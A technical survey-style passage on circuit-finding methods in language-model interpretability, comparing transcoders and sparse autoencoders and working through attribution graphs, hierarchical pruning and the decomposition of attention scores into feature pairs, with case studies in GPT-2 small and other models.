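As before, the part in brackets depends only on the weights. If it is 1.5 and feature $i$ has an activity of 4, the contribution is 3 when the head attends to that token with a weight of 0.5. On a prompt where the attention weight is 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.6.

We can also regroup the formula by moving the head's matrices onto the encoder vector. The resulting vector, $(W_O W_V)^T e_j$, is the direction at the earlier position $s$ that activates feature $j$ through this head. It acts like the encoder vector of a new feature at position $s$. Researchers can trace that feature back in the same way, or de-embed it to see which tokens it matches. The method takes $A_{ts}$ from the model's actual run.

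### Greedy search and de-embeddings

A feature in layer 8 can receive contributions from thousands of earlier features at every position, both directly and through heads. The number of complete paths back to the tokens is far too large to list, so Dunefsky and colleagues search greedily:

1. Start with the chosen feature on one prompt and compute the contribution of every earlier feature and every attention head at each source token.
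2. Keep the few largest contributions, each of which is a path of length one.
3. At the earlier end of each path, compute the contributions to that point and extend the path by the largest of them.
4. Keep the strongest of the extended paths, drop the others and repeat for a set number of steps.

A second procedure merges the surviving paths into one graph, so a feature on several paths appears as a single node. The search is fast because each step only needs dot products with activations already stored from one run. However, it discards a path as soon as one step's contribution looks small. A hundred features that each contribute 1% could together account for all of another feature's activation, and the graph might show none of them.

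The paths usually end at features in layer 0, which de-embeddings help to interpret. To de-embed a feature, the researchers take the dot product of its encoder vector with every token embedding, without using gradients. One layer-0 feature had high scores for parts of surnames, particularly Polish ones. For a later feature, the researchers can de-embed the layer-0 features most strongly connected to it. This indirect method matters because GPT-2's first MLP changes the token representations considerably before they reach later layers.

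### Transcoders compared with SAEs

A transcoder is only useful if it imitates the MLP well with few active features. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on models of 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They compared the average number of active features with the rise in the model's loss when the transcoder's or SAE's output replaced the MLP's. Transcoders did about as well as SAEs or better, which surprised the researchers, who had expected them to do worse because their task is harder.

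The result depends on how well the transcoders and SAEs were tuned. In the forum post's comparison on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues trained eight of each with different sparsity penalties but the same learning rate. SAEs might have done better with settings chosen for them, so the comparison is stronger evidence that transcoders roughly match SAEs than that they outperform them.

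They also rated 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. With samples this small, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

Replacing every MLP is also harder than replacing one, and it is closer to what a circuit of transcoder features assumes. GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.59 on the texts in the forum post. The loss rose to 4.23 when transcoders replaced all 12 MLPs, which multiplies the perplexity by about 1.9. Keeping the original first and last MLPs reduced the loss to 4.06. The model retained much of its ability with transcoders, but their errors compounded.

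Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger advantage in readability. They used the TopK function, which keeps only the $k$ most active features and so fixes the sparsity without a penalty. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\, \text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_2$$

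They added the extra term because of a limit on rank, the number of independent directions a linear map can produce. While the same features stay active, a transcoder is a linear function of its input, plus a constant. With $k = 32$, its output can change in at most 32 independent directions, but the MLP's output can change in many more. The skip matrix can supply the common linear changes, leaving the features to represent the rest.

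To measure interpretability, Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, write a description of each feature from examples that activated it. In the "fuzzing" test, the same model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other excerpts really activated the feature. The table also shows how much the language model's loss increased when each dictionary replaced an MLP:

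| Model | Active features | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% | not reported | 89.5% | 0.49% | not reported | 0.43% |
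| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | not reported | 85.7% | 1.50% | not reported | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | not reported | 84.6% | 1.60% | not reported | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders scored better than SAEs in every row. Plain transcoders were easier to describe than SAEs but increased the loss more, which is less favourable than the 2024 result. The plain transcoder also did worse with 64 active features than with 32, which suggests a training problem, because allowing more active features should let it fit the MLP at least as well. These two rows are the table's only direct comparison between plain and skip transcoders. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) nevertheless adopted skip transcoders because of these results.

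Explanations of SAE features also lost accuracy faster than explanations of transcoder features as the features' activity fell, which suggests that more SAE features respond to several things. Skip transcoders and SAEs preserved similar amounts of information for classifying text. They were also similarly prone to feature absorption, in which a specific feature, such as one for "lion", stops a general feature for words beginning with L from activating.

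These experiments used real models, whose true features nobody knows. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests both kinds of dictionary on a transformer designed with sparse MLP features, so researchers can compare what a dictionary learns with the features the model actually uses. Transcoders did better on every measure, at two levels of sparsity and with several ways of enforcing it. They did so even though an SAE with 8,192 features could in principle represent the model's 8,192 output directions exactly, and received as input the output it had to reconstruct. But the test may favour transcoders because this model's MLPs, unlike ordinary ones, have the same form as a TopK transcoder.

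Paulo and colleagues ran no circuit experiments, but they expect the lower error of skip transcoders to help with circuit analysis. Adding the skip matrix would leave connection strengths independent of the prompt, apart from normalisation, since an earlier feature's influence through it, $e_j^T W_{\text{skip}}\, d_i$, is also fixed. But it would make the connections harder to interpret, because an earlier feature could influence a later one through the skip path of every MLP in between without activating any interpretable feature.

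### A feature identified without looking at the text

Dunefsky and colleagues ran "blind case studies" to test whether the graphs help people understand a model. They chose a transcoder feature and tried to work out what activates it without seeing any text that does. They could examine connections between features on a prompt and de-embed any feature, but could not see the prompt's tokens. They imposed these rules because someone who has already seen the examples may read the expected answer into the graph.

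Their main example is feature 355 of the layer-8 transcoder, written tc8[355]. They chose one of the inputs that activated it most and examined the 37th token, where its activation was 11.91. The greedy search found contributions from that token and several earlier ones.

At the token itself, two of the strongest paths came from layer-0 features whose de-embeddings pointed to semicolons. Another came from a layer-6 feature whose connections to layer 0 also led back to semicolons. The paths through attention heads led back to features for other parts of a citation, such as years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. The researchers concluded that tc8[355] responds to semicolons between references in parentheses, as in "(Smith 2004; Jones 2006)", and the texts that activated it confirmed this.

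Of the nine reported blind studies, five succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed. A blind study is a harder test than finding a plausible explanation for a feature whose examples are already known, and the results show that the connections carry information about when a feature fires. They don't confirm every edge, because someone could guess "citation" from a semicolon, a year and a surname even if the graph left out an important step or had some of the strengths wrong.

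A separate check on tc8[355] shows how much such a graph can miss. On one input, the feature's activity was 12.48 in GPT-2 small, but it fell to 4.86, or 39% of its original value, when transcoders replaced the MLPs of the earlier layers. The semicolon and citation features could explain what the feature responds to, but the transcoders did not reproduce how strongly it responded.

### The greater-than task

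Dunefsky and colleagues then applied transcoders to the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1737 to the year 17" and should give more probability to endings above 37 than to those below. Michael Hanna and others had already traced this behaviour to certain attention heads and late MLP layers, including the MLP in layer 10, and had examined individual neurons there.

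A transcoder for layer 10 divides the same computation differently, into features that each have an encoder vector and a decoder vector. Researchers can trace the encoder vector back through attention to the starting year, and use the decoder vector's dot products with the unembedding to see which final years the feature promotes. A feature that helps with the task might activate for starting years in a certain range and raise the logits of years above that range.

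The researchers ranked neurons and transcoder features by importance, kept a growing number of each, and measured how strongly the model still preferred later years. Transcoder features did better than neurons when only a few units were kept, but they lost this advantage when adding one feature, tc10[5315], made the score drop sharply.

The drop in the curve alone does not show whether tc10[5315] is a mistake. The original MLP may include a component that works against the right answer, in which case a circuit that contains it can score worse while describing the model more accurately, as with the MIB scores. But the feature could also be a flaw in the transcoder that the reconstruction error normally offsets.

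The comparison with neurons is fairer than the one in the Pythia experiments because it uses hidden-layer neurons, so the features' lead can't be attributed to choosing the wrong neurons. However, the comparison covers only one layer and one task, and the features kept their lead only while the circuit was small.

### Missing errors and unexplained attention

Marks and colleagues had included reconstruction errors as nodes in their graphs. Dunefsky and colleagues left them out and suggested only that they could be added later. In the example with three features, suppose the true output of the earlier MLP on prompt A includes an error $\varepsilon = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5)$. Its contribution to feature $j$ is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2$, so the feature's true activity is 6.8. A graph of the three features would show 5.8 of input before the bias but omit the 2 from the error,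 which an error node would at least record.

Transcoder circuit analysis also can't explain attention patterns, a limitation it shares with any method that freezes them. In the citation example, the graph can show that a head moved information about a year to the semicolon, but not why the head attended to the year. The connection strengths therefore describe what would move between two tokens if a head attended from one to the other, but they can't predict whether it will do so on a new text.

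The circuits come from nine features and one established task in a small model. Dunefsky and colleagues also trained transcoders on two larger models, but tested them without tracing comparable circuits. Ameisen and colleagues later applied the approach to larger models using cross-layer transcoders, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) kept a separate 163,840-feature transcoder for each MLP to find circuits in the Qwen-3 models.

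## Linear computation graphs and hierarchical attribution in GPT-2 small

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), from the Fudan team that had studied Othello-GPT in February, published a similar method between the April 2024 forum post on transcoders and the June paper. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* builds circuits in GPT-2 small from SAEs and transcoders, and adds a way to prune the graph during a single backward pass. The team's software page, OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, dates the work to 22 May.

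Their preprint introduces the transcoder as a new method called a "skip SAE". Neither the preprint nor *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* discusses the other, so the two groups probably reached the design independently. When Ge and colleagues presented the work at an ICML workshop that year, their abstract used the word "transcoder". A skip SAE is an ordinary transcoder, without the extra linear path of the skip transcoders that Paulo and colleagues introduced in 2025.

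### Making every edge linear

In the Othello work, the team had a dictionary on the output of every layer but had to freeze each neuron's gate to trace through an MLP. Ge and colleagues kept the SAEs on attention outputs and replaced those on MLP outputs with transcoders. Each dictionary starts with 24,576 features. In eight of the 12 layers, the transcoder was sparser and more accurate than an SAE trained on the MLP's output.

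As in the Othello work, the vector entering any module is then a sum of earlier features and reconstruction errors, along with a position embedding, which tells the model where the token stands. If a feature $u$ is active, its ReLU changes nothing, so its activity is its bias $b_u$ plus a weighted sum of the activities of earlier nodes:

$$a_u = b_u + \sum_v k_{v \to u}\, a_v$$

For a transcoder feature, $k_{v \to u}$ is the fixed connection strength from the previous section. For a feature of an attention layer, it is the connection strength through each head's OV circuit times that head's attention weight, summed over the heads. Both calculations hold the normalisation factor constant, and the second also holds the attention pattern constant. Dunefsky and colleagues made the same assumptions but had no dictionary for attention outputs, so they could include heads only as intermediate steps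 between MLP features. With such a dictionary, the graph can contain a node for the combined output of several heads. After tracing the graph, Ge and colleagues return to the important heads and divide their attention scores among pairs of features. In February 2026 the team extended this approach with Complete Replacement Models, which OpenMOSS describes as also replacing attention with a sparse network.

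The L1 penalty used in training slightly distorts the edges because it makes every feature a little too weak. For a feature with true strength $g$ and activity $f$, the loss $(g - f)^2 + \alpha f$ is lowest at $f = g - \alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a feature of strength 2 gets an activity of 1.75, and everything it contributes shrinks by an eighth. To correct this, Ge and colleagues froze the encoders after training, then retrained the decoders and a per-feature scaling factor without the penalty.

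### The ReLU inside each node

The graph as a whole is nonlinear even though its edges are linear, because each feature contains a ReLU, which causes the same two errors as the neurons' gates in the Othello method. If feature $u$ receives +6 from $v$ and −4 from $w$, then $v$ is attributed 6, but deleting it lowers the activity of $u$ only from 2 to 0. Deleting $v$ could also activate a feature that $v$ was suppressing, which the graph omits because it was inactive on this prompt.

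Ge and colleagues justify the linear treatment with a thought experiment in which the features that are inactive on a given prompt are ignored. The output on that prompt stays the same, and only linear operations remain. They concede that ignoring inactive neurons would do the same for the original MLP. Their Othello method did roughly this, and its shares also added up exactly when biases were included. Transcoders provide better units of analysis. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, while the transcoders have on average between 20 and 95 active features per token, many of which a person can interpret.

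According to the abstract, the method does "not require linear approximation", unlike the gradient estimates of Marks and colleagues. This is true of the network with transcoders in place, as long as the same features stay active and the attention patterns and normalisation factors stay fixed, but not of GPT-2 itself, because the transcoders are trained to approximate its MLPs. For example, if an MLP squares its input and a transcoder feature approximates this as 1.9 times the input, then at an input of 2 the MLP gives 4, the feature supplies 3.8 and the error is 0.2. If the input changes to 1 and the error is held at 0.2, the graph predicts 1.9 + 0.2 = 2.1, but the MLP gives 1.

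Adding the error back makes the two networks agree only on the prompt where the error was measured, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes of the 2025 graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compare their error-corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

### Pruning during the backward pass

The full graph is too large to read. Based on the averages that Ge and colleagues report, about 1,850 features are active per token across the attention SAEs and transcoders, so a 14-token IOI prompt would have about 26,000 feature nodes.

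They score each node $v$ by its attribution to a target $t$, which may be a logit or an intermediate feature:

$$\text{attr}_{v,t} = a_v\, \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}$$

The derivative multiplies the edge weights along each path from $v$ to $t$ and adds up the paths. The usual procedure computes every score and then drops the nodes below a threshold $\tau$. Hierarchical attribution drops them on the way:

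1. Give the target a gradient of 1, and visit the other nodes in reverse order, so that a node comes up only after everything it feeds into.
2. Compute the node's gradient by multiplying each outgoing edge weight by the gradient of the node at its far end, and adding the products.
3. Multiply this gradient by the node's activity to get its attribution.
4. If the attribution is below $\tau$, set the gradient to zero and drop the node. Otherwise keep both.

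Once a node's gradient is zero, nothing upstream can earn credit through it. Consider an invented graph with two leaves, A with activity 5 and B with activity 3. A middle node M has the activity $1 \times 5 - 1.5 \times 3 = 0.5$. The target T adds M to twice B, which gives $0.5 + 6 = 6.5$. With a threshold of 2, the two procedures keep different nodes:

| Node | Activity | Gradient, full pass | Attribution, full pass | Gradient, hierarchical | Attribution, hierarchical |
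|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 (dropped) | 1, then set to 0 | 0.5 (dropped) |
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 (kept) | 0 | 0 (dropped) |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 (dropped) | 2 | 6 (kept) |

Thresholding after the full pass keeps A but drops M, A's only route to T, so the remaining circuit explains none of the target. Hierarchical attribution keeps B, which supplies 6 of the 6.5. The full pass gave B a low score because it included B's negative effect through M, even though M would be dropped.

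Ge and colleagues compared the procedures on 20 IOI prompts at 30 thresholds, plotting the share of the logit recovered against the number of nodes left. Hierarchical attribution did better throughout. The measure suits this method, however, because a stranded node like A adds to the size of a circuit but recovers nothing. The result shows that hierarchical attribution recovers more of the logit with the same number of nodes in the linear graph, but not that GPT-2 would keep more of the behaviour if one ablated everything else.

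The pruning rule is also biased against inhibition. It compares the signed attribution with a positive threshold, so it removes every node that lowers the target, however strongly. Suppose feature Q suppresses feature R, and R suppresses the right answer. The rule removes R because its attribution is negative, and Q's positive effect through R is then no longer counted. Marks and colleagues avoided this by thresholding absolute values.

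Like the greedy search of Dunefsky and colleagues, hierarchical attribution can miss effects spread across many nodes that each contribute little, and it then drops anything that acts only through those nodes. Pruning before the graph is complete is still common for practical reasons. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

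### The leaf theorem

Some nodes have no inputs: the features of the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the errors. Ge and colleagues call these leaves, and prove that their attributions add up to the activity of the target:

$$a_t = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{leaves}} \text{attr}_{v,t}$$

The proof replaces the activity of each non-leaf node with the weighted sum of its inputs, repeating this until only leaves are left. In the four-node graph, A contributes 5 and B contributes 1.5, for a total of 6.5. M isn't added separately because its 0.5 is already included in the contributions of A and B.

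As stated, the theorem omits the encoder biases. If M had a bias of −0.2, its activity would be 0.3 and T would be 6.3, but A and B would still add up to 6.5. Treating each bias as a separate leaf makes the sum exact again. Ge and colleagues removed the decoder biases from their dictionaries to simplify the analysis. Elsewhere in the paper they give biases a separate share of a module's output, but they don't do this in the formula for the graph.

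Removing the errors changes more. Ge and colleagues delete all error nodes before pruning because they consider them uninterpretable. The theorem still holds for the remaining graph, but the sum is now the value that the linear formula assigns to the target, which may differ from the model's own logit. For example, suppose a feature receives +3 from an error and −2 from a token, so its activation is 1. Without the error, the formula assigns the feature −2 and passes that value to later nodes, even though a ReLU feature can't be negative.

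The errors are large enough for this to matter. The SAE for the layer-3 attention output explains only 69% of the variance, and the transcoders for layers 4 to 7 each explain about 73%.

A circuit's score also depends on which nodes count as leaves after pruning. A middle node may pass the threshold when none of its inputs do, which leaves it without inputs. Counting it as a leaf at its original activity would credit the circuit with activity it doesn't explain, so the sum must include only the original leaves.

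Ge and colleagues see the theorem as a way to evaluate a circuit without intervening in the model, which does avoid the backup behaviour that ablation can trigger. But they also describe the result as the circuit's causal effect, which I think claims too much. The sum divides up the output of one run. It can't predict what GPT-2 would do if the rest of the graph were missing, which would depend partly on backup behaviour.

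### A feature for being inside brackets

The clearest and smallest circuit in the paper involves a feature in the layer-1 attention SAE that is active on tokens inside square brackets, and more active when the brackets are nested more deeply. Because the feature is so early in the model, Ge and colleagues could read off the direct contributions to it without hierarchical attribution. The other circuits deal with induction, in which a model repeats an earlier sequence, and with IOI.

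They used a template of the form "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". Most of the feature's activity comes from an opening-bracket feature in the layer-0 transcoder:

| Token | Open brackets around it | Share from the opening-bracket feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 104.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 102.6% |
| 3 | 1, after another has closed | 314.2% |

On average, 83.8% of this contribution passes through head 1 of layer 1. A closing-bracket feature in layer 0 suppresses the in-bracket feature through the same head. The head attends to both kinds of bracket whatever the current token is, mainly because of a constant bias in the head. Its attention to an opening bracket is strong just after the bracket appears and weakens as the sentence goes on, so nearer brackets contribute more.

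A share can exceed 100% because it is a fraction of the net total, which includes negative contributions from other nodes. If the feature's activity at "3" were 2, the opening brackets would add 6.28 and everything else would subtract 4.28. The share rises from 102.6% at "2" to 314.2% at "3", possibly because the total is smaller now that one closing bracket counts against it, so the opening brackets don't necessarily contribute three times as much at "3".

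Hierarchical attribution would have left out the half of this mechanism that detects that a bracket has closed. The closing-bracket feature lowers the target, so the signed threshold would remove it from the circuit.

Freezing the attention pattern hides another part of what a closing bracket does. Suppose the head spreads its attention evenly over the brackets so far, and that an opening bracket adds 3 per unit of attention while a closing bracket subtracts 3. At "2", two opening brackets each get half the attention, so the activity is 3. At "3", three brackets each get a third. The two opening brackets add 2 in total and the closing bracket subtracts 1, so the activity is 1. The closing bracket has lowered the activity by 2, but the graph attributes only 1 of that to it. The other 1 was lost because the closing bracket drew attention away from the opening brackets, which an edge computed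 with fixed attention can't record. Ge and colleagues report no experiment that removes either bracket feature from the model, so the size of this effect in GPT-2 is unknown.

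## Feature circuits through attention layers

As the bracket example showed, a graph with frozen attention patterns can trace what a head copies, because copying is linear once the patterns are fixed, but it cannot show why the head attends where it does. The attention pattern is harder to explain because each score depends on two tokens at once and is then normalized against the scores for all the other tokens the head could attend to.

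### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

Before the softmax, a head gives each pair of tokens a score, $s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, for token $i$ (the query) attending to token $j$ (the key). In the Othello work, He and colleagues replaced both residual-stream vectors with sums of dictionary features, and Ge and colleagues did the same in GPT-2 small. Leaving out biases and errors, and holding the normalisation fixed, the score becomes

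$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_p \sum_q a_{i,p}\, a_{j,q}\, \big( d_p^T W_Q^T W_K\, d_q \big)$$

Here $a_{i,p}$ is the activity of feature $p$ at the query token, $a_{j,q}$ is the activity of feature $q$ at the key token, and $d_p$ and $d_q$ are their directions. The part in brackets depends only on the weights and determines how strongly that pair of features raises or lowers the head's score.

Suppose a text contains "WebM" and later "Web" again, and we want to know why a head attends from the second "Web" to the "M". With invented figures, the score might break down like this:

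| Query feature on "Web" | Key feature on "M" | Activities | Pair strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Web" | previous token was "Web" | 3 × 2 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| "Web" | capital letter | 3 × 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| noun | previous token was "Web" | 1 × 2 | 0 | 0 |
| noun | capital letter | 1 × 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The total is 5.3. If the only other token has a score of 0.8, the softmax gives "M" 99% of the attention. Without the first pair, the total would be 0.5, and "M" would get 43%.

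The two features produce the 4.8 together, and it can't be divided between them. Removing either one removes all of it, so crediting each with the effect of its removal would count the 4.8 twice.

A large contribution to the score may also have no effect on the attention pattern. Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the weights at 99% and 1%, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A query feature that interacts with something present at every key token, such as a constant bias, could therefore supply most of a score without changing where the head attends.

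The main practical difficulty is the number of feature pairs. If 100 features are active at the query token and 100 at the key token, a single attention score has 100 × 100 = 10,000 terms. The copying step has only 100 terms for each target feature and source token. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and a 20-token prompt has 210 allowed combinations of query and key, so one layer would have about 25 million score terms. Ge and colleagues split the residual stream into the features of every earlier module, which in late layers gives well over 1,000 active features per token and more than a million terms per score. Sorting the terms by size helps only if a few large ones account for most of the score.

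### The "WebM" circuit in GPT-2 small

Ge and colleagues worked through a real case of this kind with the prompt "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." On the second "Web", GPT-2 small should predict "M". This is induction, since "M" followed "Web" earlier in the text. They started from an attention feature that is active on the second "Web" and promotes single capital letters, then traced both what activates it and why the head involved attends to the first "M":

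1. At the first "M", head 2 of layer 2 attends to the previous token and writes features that mean "the previous token was Web". Its preference for the previous token comes from layer-0 attention features that collect information about position.
2. At the second "Web", features from the first two MLP layers indicate that the current token is "Web".
3. In head 1 of layer 5, these "Web" features interact with the "previous token was Web" features, which raises the score for the first "M".
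4. The head copies "M" forward. One layer-0 feature for "M" supplies 35.0% of the capital-letter feature's activity, and seven others for "M" or for capital letters supply another 33.0%.

A graph with frozen attention would show only the last step, that the model predicts "M" because "M" occurred earlier. It would omit the match between the two "Web" tokens that led the head to that "M". Ge and colleagues recover the match by first tracing the copied content, then expanding the important heads' attention scores into feature pairs, and finally tracing the features in the largest pairs back through earlier layers. They can repeat this for each earlier head that matters.

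The evidence for the third step is weaker than for the fourth. They say the top contributors to the score have the "Web" pairs in common, which leaves open how much of the score those pairs account for. They also chose the input by hand and did not test the circuit by removing either side of the pair.

### Finding what heads copy

Other researchers concentrated on the copying half of the problem. In "Using Features For Easy Circuit Identification", a March 2024 note, Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones of Anthropic worked from a single example. They trained an SAE on the layer-9 residual stream of an 18-layer model and gave the model the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They scored each feature on "Jordan" by multiplying its activation by the gradient, along the feature's direction, of the logit difference between "basketball" and "golf". One feature scored clearly highest,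 and the texts that activated it most contained words such as "layup" and "point guard".

They then multiplied the feature's direction by each later head's OV matrices and by the unembedding to find the heads that would turn it into a prediction of "basketball". The top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads produced baseball words from a baseball feature and tennis words from a tennis feature, so they seem to extract whichever sport a person plays. But this calculation shows only what a head would write if it attended to "Jordan", not why it attends there.

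The note also includes a check on another group of features, which respond to the ends of full names such as "Judas Priest". These features had high scores for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth but not for Serena Williams. Batson and colleagues suspected that the model needed the surname in the first two cases but could recognise the tennis player from "Serena" alone. When they changed a few athletes' surnames to Smith, the model's predictions stayed the same in exactly the cases where these features had scored low.

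To describe more systematically what attention layers write, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of a layer's heads, joined end to end before the output matrix mixes them. They trained one for every layer of GPT-2 small and for single layers of two other models. Each feature's decoder vector has a separate slice for each head, and the length of the slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. If two slices have lengths 0.6 and 0.2 and the rest are zero, the feature is 75% attributable to the first head and 25% to the second.

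That attribution depends only on the weights. For a particular prompt, they also split the feature's activity by head and, with the attention pattern frozen, by source token. Repeating the split by source token traces a feature back through several attention layers. Without transcoders, their tool could not trace features through MLPs.

Kissane and colleagues judged, on average, 80% of the sampled features in GPT-2 small to be interpretable. The share ranged from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in three of the early layers. In layer 6 of Gemma-2B, it was 66%. They inspected only 30 features per layer, so the 60% for layer 8 is compatible with a true share between about 42% and 75%.

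Many features were specific cases of induction. One is active when the current token was followed by "board" earlier in the text. To test this description, researchers wrote a rule that detects such tokens and compared it with the feature on a million tokens. The feature's stronger activations matched the rule well. The feature stayed off in 68 cases where the rule applied, but "board" was not the right prediction in any of them, often because another token was a better prediction.

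They also examined the ten features most attributable to each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The features suggested why the model has so many induction heads. Some of these heads act mainly when a long stretch of text repeats, and others when only a short one does. A further analysis of the heads supported this explanation.

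Identifying an attention head is not enough to explain what it does on a prompt. Attention-output features help, but they do not explain how the attention pattern is computed. Researchers at Anthropic later added such features to circuit-tracing graphs and could see at which layer and token the information moved. They gained less than they had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

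### Learning which pairs matter

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to learn the other half directly. They objected to training ordinary SAEs on queries and keys because much of what those vectors contain never affects attention. Suppose three tokens have scores of 6, −2 and −5. The third gets an attention weight of about 0.00002, and raising its score to −3 increases that to only about 0.0001. An SAE that has to reproduce the queries and keys accurately would use features to represent differences like this one.

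They instead trained two sparse networks together for one layer of GPT-2 small. Both networks read the residual stream, and one predicted the layer's queries while the other predicted its keys. The main training objective was to make the resulting attention patterns match the model's own. Each network had 2,400 features, of which 14 to 20 were active on a typical token.

They then computed the strength of every query–key pair for every head, about 69 million numbers (2,400 × 2,400 × 12), and trained a mask to remove as many pairs as possible while keeping the attention patterns accurate. In each of the three layers they tried, the mask kept only 25,000 to 51,000 pairs, and the model's loss stayed close to normal when it used the reconstructed patterns.

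The reduction is smaller than it looks, because between 80% and 95% of the features in both networks never activated. With 80% of the features dead on each side, only about 2.8 million of the 69 million entries could matter, and with 95% dead, only about 173,000. The mask still removed most of the pairs of live features. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that so many features may be dead because attention uses few of the features in the residual stream, but they also think their training was poor.

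Some of the surviving pairs are easy to interpret. In layer 10, a query feature active on months pairs with a key feature active on numbers, which would help the model complete a date. Another query feature is active on a large share of tokens, which is unusual for a sparse dictionary. One of the key features it pairs with most strongly is active only on the start-of-text marker. Heads often attend there when they have nothing useful to copy, so this pair may switch heads off.

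Two heads in layer 10 had the same most active pair, a query feature and a key feature for names, although earlier work had found that one head promotes the name it attends to and the other suppresses it. A complete account therefore needs to cover both where a head attends and what it copies, and Wynroe and Sharkey had no dictionary for what the heads copy. They also found many pairs hard to interpret. The method may be hard to scale, because it has to build the full table of pairs before the mask can shrink it.

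### Why circuit tracing froze the patterns

Ameisen and colleagues designed circuit tracing to keep attention patterns fixed. This keeps the interactions between features linear, so each edge has a definite value. If the patterns could vary, one feature's contribution would depend on which other features were active. They present freezing as a standard way to split the problem, leaving the patterns for a second step, and they chose case studies in which attention was not central.

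Ameisen and colleagues concede that on many other prompts the resulting graphs are "essentially useless". For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features that promote "Sally", and to the output. It does not show that the model picked "Sally" because the word followed "Aunt" before. Researchers had already explained this behavior, called induction, in two-layer models in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues call this case a kind of regression.

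In a multiple-choice question the omission is worse, because the token the model attends to determines the answer. The researchers asked the model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers looked further and found three features, missing from the graph, that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features matter.

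Ameisen and colleagues mention another obstacle to expanding the scores, besides the number of pairs. If one attention behaviour is spread over several heads, each head's score may reflect only part of the explanation, mixed with parts of other explanations. They call this attention superposition, by analogy with features spread over neurons.

In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported evidence for attention superposition, the spreading of attention features across multiple heads, in *Progress on Attention*. They trained multitoken transcoders, in which each feature reads from one token and writes to another. Each feature uses its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns to move information between tokens. When the researchers restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoders typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach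 the same error. The features also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. Multitoken transcoders also still use the model's attention patterns without explaining them.

The same update describes an attempt to avoid the quadratic growth in feature pairs. In "QK diagonalization", each query feature interacts only with its matching key feature, so 100 features on each side give 100 terms instead of 10,000. With one direction per feature, Jermyn and colleagues could not reproduce the attention patterns accurately using a reasonable number of active features. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, and adding more did not help. They suspected that no reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs can describe how attention patterns form, though they could not rule out a training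 problem.

### Putting attention back into the graphs

Three months later, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) returned to the full expansion of the attention score into pairs. They kept the biases and reconstruction errors as extra terms on the query and key sides, so the contributions add up to the exact score, and ranked the contributions by size.

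Knowing which scores to expand also requires knowing which heads carry each edge of the graph. This is hard with transcoders because features several layers apart can influence each other through long chains of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal has 13 ways to cross each layer, through one of the heads or along the residual stream. Over five layers, that gives 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible routes, not counting the different token positions it could pass through.

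Kamath and colleagues avoid the chains by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one attention layer, and they can split its attention part into each head's contribution. However, edges through MLPs are again gradient estimates, which may hold only near the prompt. They had tried combining multitoken transcoders with attention-output SAEs, which would have let them keep transcoders for the MLPs, but errors accumulated over the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

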